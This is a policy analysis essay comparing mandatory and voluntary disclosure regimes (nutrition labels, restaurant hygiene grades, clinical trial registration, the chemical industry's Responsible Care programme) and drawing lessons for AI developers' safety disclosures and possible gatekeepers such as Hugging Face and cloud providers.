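Food companies in the United States could choose whether to print nutrition labels on most products until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act made the labels compulsory. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, studied salad dressings using label information and supermarket scanner data from before and after the change. Every low-fat dressing had a label before the law, while most of the higher-fat ones did not.

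This is how unravelling should begin, but it stopped partway. Fat content still varied widely among the unlabelled dressings, so shoppers could guess that an unlabelled dressing was not low-fat but couldn't tell how much fat it had. The fattest dressings lost significant sales once they had labels, so shoppers had evidently not assumed the worst about them before.

Nutrition labels are cheap to print and easy to check, and fat is measured in an agreed unit. Many companies stayed silent even under those conditions, so it is not surprising that AI developers do too. Mathios could find out what the silent companies had been hiding only because the law made them disclose it, and no law has done this for AI yet. DeepSeek and Alibaba could be silent because their safety practices are poor, like the makers of the fattest dressings, or because they see nothing to gain from disclosure, like the makers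 of the middling ones.

The biggest difference between food labels and AI disclosure is that a fatty dressing mainly harms the person who buys it, while most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff, in *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?*, conclude that mandatory labels are usually better at informing buyers than at reducing harm to third parties. They also note that such labels may at first change what manufacturers produce more than what shoppers buy. A duty to publish could therefore lead AI developers to improve their models even if few customers read what they publish.

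### Restaurant hygiene grades

Los Angeles County introduced restaurant hygiene grades in January 1998, after a television station used hidden cameras to film dirty kitchens. County inspectors already scored restaurants out of 100, and they now also gave each one a grade card after its next inspection, with an A for at least 90 points, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Some of the county's 88 cities quickly required restaurants to display the card, while others let owners choose for months.

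In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) compared voluntary and required posting of restaurant hygiene grades. They studied 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998, along with hospital admissions across California.

| Estimated effect | Voluntary posting | Required posting |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection score | Up 3.25 points (3.9%) | Up 4.40 points (5.3%) |
| Revenue with an A | Up 3.3% | Up 5.7% |
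| Revenue with a B | Not clearly different from an A | Up 0.7% |
| Revenue with a C | Not clearly different from an A | Down 1% |
| Hospital admissions for food-related illness (later disputed) | Down 13% | Down 20% |

Voluntary posting raised restaurants' scores about three-quarters as much as required posting did. However, owners in the voluntary cities may have cleaned up because they expected a mandate soon, so Jin and Leslie do not treat this as strong evidence for or against unravelling. They also had no data on which restaurants put up their cards.

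The revenue figures may explain why some restaurants could afford to hide a bad grade. News coverage had emphasised the compulsory rule, so customers who saw no card probably thought the inspector hadn't come yet. They could mistake a restaurant hiding a B for one that had no grade, much as people can mistake an AI developer that withholds bad results for one that has run no tests.

Some of the rise in scores came from lenient inspectors. After the cards were introduced, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest score that earned an A. The fall in hospital admissions was therefore important evidence that the restaurants really had become cleaner.

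That finding has not held up well. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the five years of hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began, so admissions there were already falling from a peak in 1994. They also found the same "effect" when they applied the original method to Southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading policies. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue.

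In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) still argued that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California, but acknowledged that the fall was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) found this implausible for a region of more than 55,000 square miles, especially because the drop appeared everywhere at once. The outbreak is the more convincing explanation. By 2019, nearly 30 places around the world had adopted restaurant grading since the original study, often after debates that cited the health finding.

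In cities where posting was voluntary, restaurant owners decided only whether to show a card. The county chose the test, carried it out and wrote the result in a standard format. An AI developer usually does all of this itself, so the success of voluntary posting in Los Angeles is weak evidence of how well voluntary model cards will work. The cluster of restaurant scores at 90 also points to a risk for AI, where a company could have strong reasons to keep a model's test score just below a threshold that triggers costly safeguards.

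### Clinical trials

Drug companies could once avoid mentioning a trial if they disliked the result. Registration makes this harder by putting the trial's existence on public record. The US National Library of Medicine opened the ClinicalTrials.gov registry in 2000, and US law required companies to register some trials for serious or life-threatening conditions.

Medical journals then went further than the law. In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its member journals would not publish results from ongoing trials that had not registered by September 2005, according to *The ICMJE and URM*. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted the entries on either side of the deadline:

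| | May 20, 2005 | October 11, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| All registered studies | 13,153 | 22,714 |
| Organisations registering studies | 667 | 1,969 |
| Trials of treatments, registered by companies | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Trials of treatments, registered by universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |

Trial registrations rose by 73% in under five months, with a spike in the weeks around the deadline. The journals' policy also brought in trials that the law did not cover. The number of registered company studies with no legal duty to register rose from 77 to 1,348, and more than half of the newly registered trials from universities and similar organisations took place outside the United States.

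The entries also improved, though unevenly. In May, Merck described the treatment only vaguely for 120 of its 132 drug trials. By October, it did so in only one of 184 entries. But companies left the main outcome field blank in 24% of the new records, which the registry allowed. The editors had warned that they would treat missing or uninformative entries as inadequate (ICMJE, 2005).

The journals did not enforce this strictly. *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias* examined trials that member journals published in the first two and a half years of the policy. More than a third had missing or misplaced outcome information in the registry. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites a 2009 study which found that 28% of trials in ten leading journals had not been registered. A gatekeeper can therefore greatly increase disclosure without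 checking every entry, but companies and researchers will take advantage of the gaps.

The later legal duty to report results worked less well. A 2007 US law requires sponsors of certain trials to post results on the registry within a year of completing the main measurements. Regulators took a decade to finalise the rules. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre) found 4,209 trials that were due to report by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of them (40.9%), and on time or late for 2,686 (63.8%). Trials sponsored by the US government had the worst record, with 31.4% reported on time.

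DeVito and colleagues suggest that the apparent lack of enforcement may explain this. The Food and Drug Administration can fine a sponsor around $10,000 a day, so a trial one year overdue could cost the sponsor about $3.65 million, more than three times California's maximum for one violation of SB 53. But the agency issued its first formal notice of noncompliance only in 2021, and by April 2026 it had not collected a fine, according to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*. The agency's own analysis found no results for 29.6% of the trials that probably had to report.

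Regulators have since become more active. In March 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. It sent formal letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October (Russo (2026), *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). Warnings can work without a fine. For example, Ocugen received a notice in 2022 and posted its missing results within the 30-day deadline.

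Registering a trial takes much less effort than reporting its results, and a plan contains no unfavorable results, so these cases don't establish that gatekeepers work better than laws. Similarly, more AI companies publish safety frameworks than test results. Still, a journal could apply its penalty whenever a researcher submitted a paper, while a fine depended on an agency deciding to act.

The journals also required researchers to register new trials before enrolling participants, when nobody knew the results. AI developers could similarly list their planned dangerous-capability evaluations before running them. But a drug trial usually has one fixed treatment and one main outcome, whereas developers keep changing their models and inventing new tests, so they would need to update the list often.

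### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, when public trust in the industry was falling after disasters such as the Union Carbide plant accident that killed thousands in Bhopal, India. Every member of the main trade association had to adopt its ten principles and six codes. Under the codes, companies had to reduce waste, for instance, but each could decide by how much. Members assessed their own progress and reported it to the association, which expelled nobody for falling short.

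In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members improved faster than other chemical companies. They used emissions data for 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, and compared each facility with others of its size and type.

They found no evidence that membership helped. Companies with worse emissions for their size and sector were more likely to belong. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members in some statistical models, and about equally fast in those that controlled for fixed differences between companies. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could have truthfully advertised large improvements since joining.

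The study has limits. Members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. The models explained only a small part of the differences in improvement. King and Lenox also could not rule out that members did better in areas other than emissions, such as preparing for accidents.

Under AI safety frameworks, as under the Responsible Care codes, companies largely set their own targets. But the two may attract different kinds of companies. Polluters had reason to join a respectable programme to deflect criticism, while the Seoul signatories include several of the developers that publish most about safety.

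Researchers could test the chemical industry's Responsible Care program only because a separate law made both members and non-members report their emissions. Nobody can run the same test on AI pledges, because companies that don't sign often publish no comparable safety results.

King and Lenox contrast the programme with the nuclear industry's self-regulation, which another researcher had judged highly successful. A government regulator backed the nuclear industry's own body and could punish companies that ignored that body. By 2002, the chemical industry said it had replaced its old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King later argued that effective schemes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use outside checks (Tuck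 School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

### Who could be the gatekeeper for AI?

The medical journals had several advantages as gatekeepers. Researchers badly wanted to publish in them, the editors acted together, and a journal with plenty of submissions lost little by rejecting an unregistered trial. Potential gatekeepers in AI have some of these advantages, but probably none has all of them.

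Hugging Face is the closest equivalent because it could refuse to host a model without safety documents. It evidently hasn't required even a basic model card, since many of its models have none. Requiring a card would change little for the most popular models, because nearly all of them already have one. Requiring a field on dangerous-capability evaluations would do more, particularly if developers had to write "not tested" instead of leaving it blank. A large developer could still distribute its model from its own website, but it would lose a convenient way to reach users.

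Cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models, so they could ask for a system card before listing one. But they earn money from every model they list, and a provider that turned away a popular one might lose customers to a rival. Acting together would solve this, though competition law could restrict it. King and Lenox note that competition law often limits how far companies in an industry can punish one another for breaking collective agreements.

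Large customers and insurers can ask for safety documents before signing a contract. A bank or government department with a big enough budget might get test results that a developer has never published. But a private request doesn't lead to public disclosure unless the customer insists on it, and most customers have little reason to. An insurer would care mainly about losses it might have to pay for, so it would have little reason to ask about biological weapons if its policy excluded or capped catastrophic damage.

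The Chinese government already acts as a gatekeeper through its security assessments of models before release. The assessments give officials at least as much leverage as the journals had, but the known rules don't require companies to publish what they submit.
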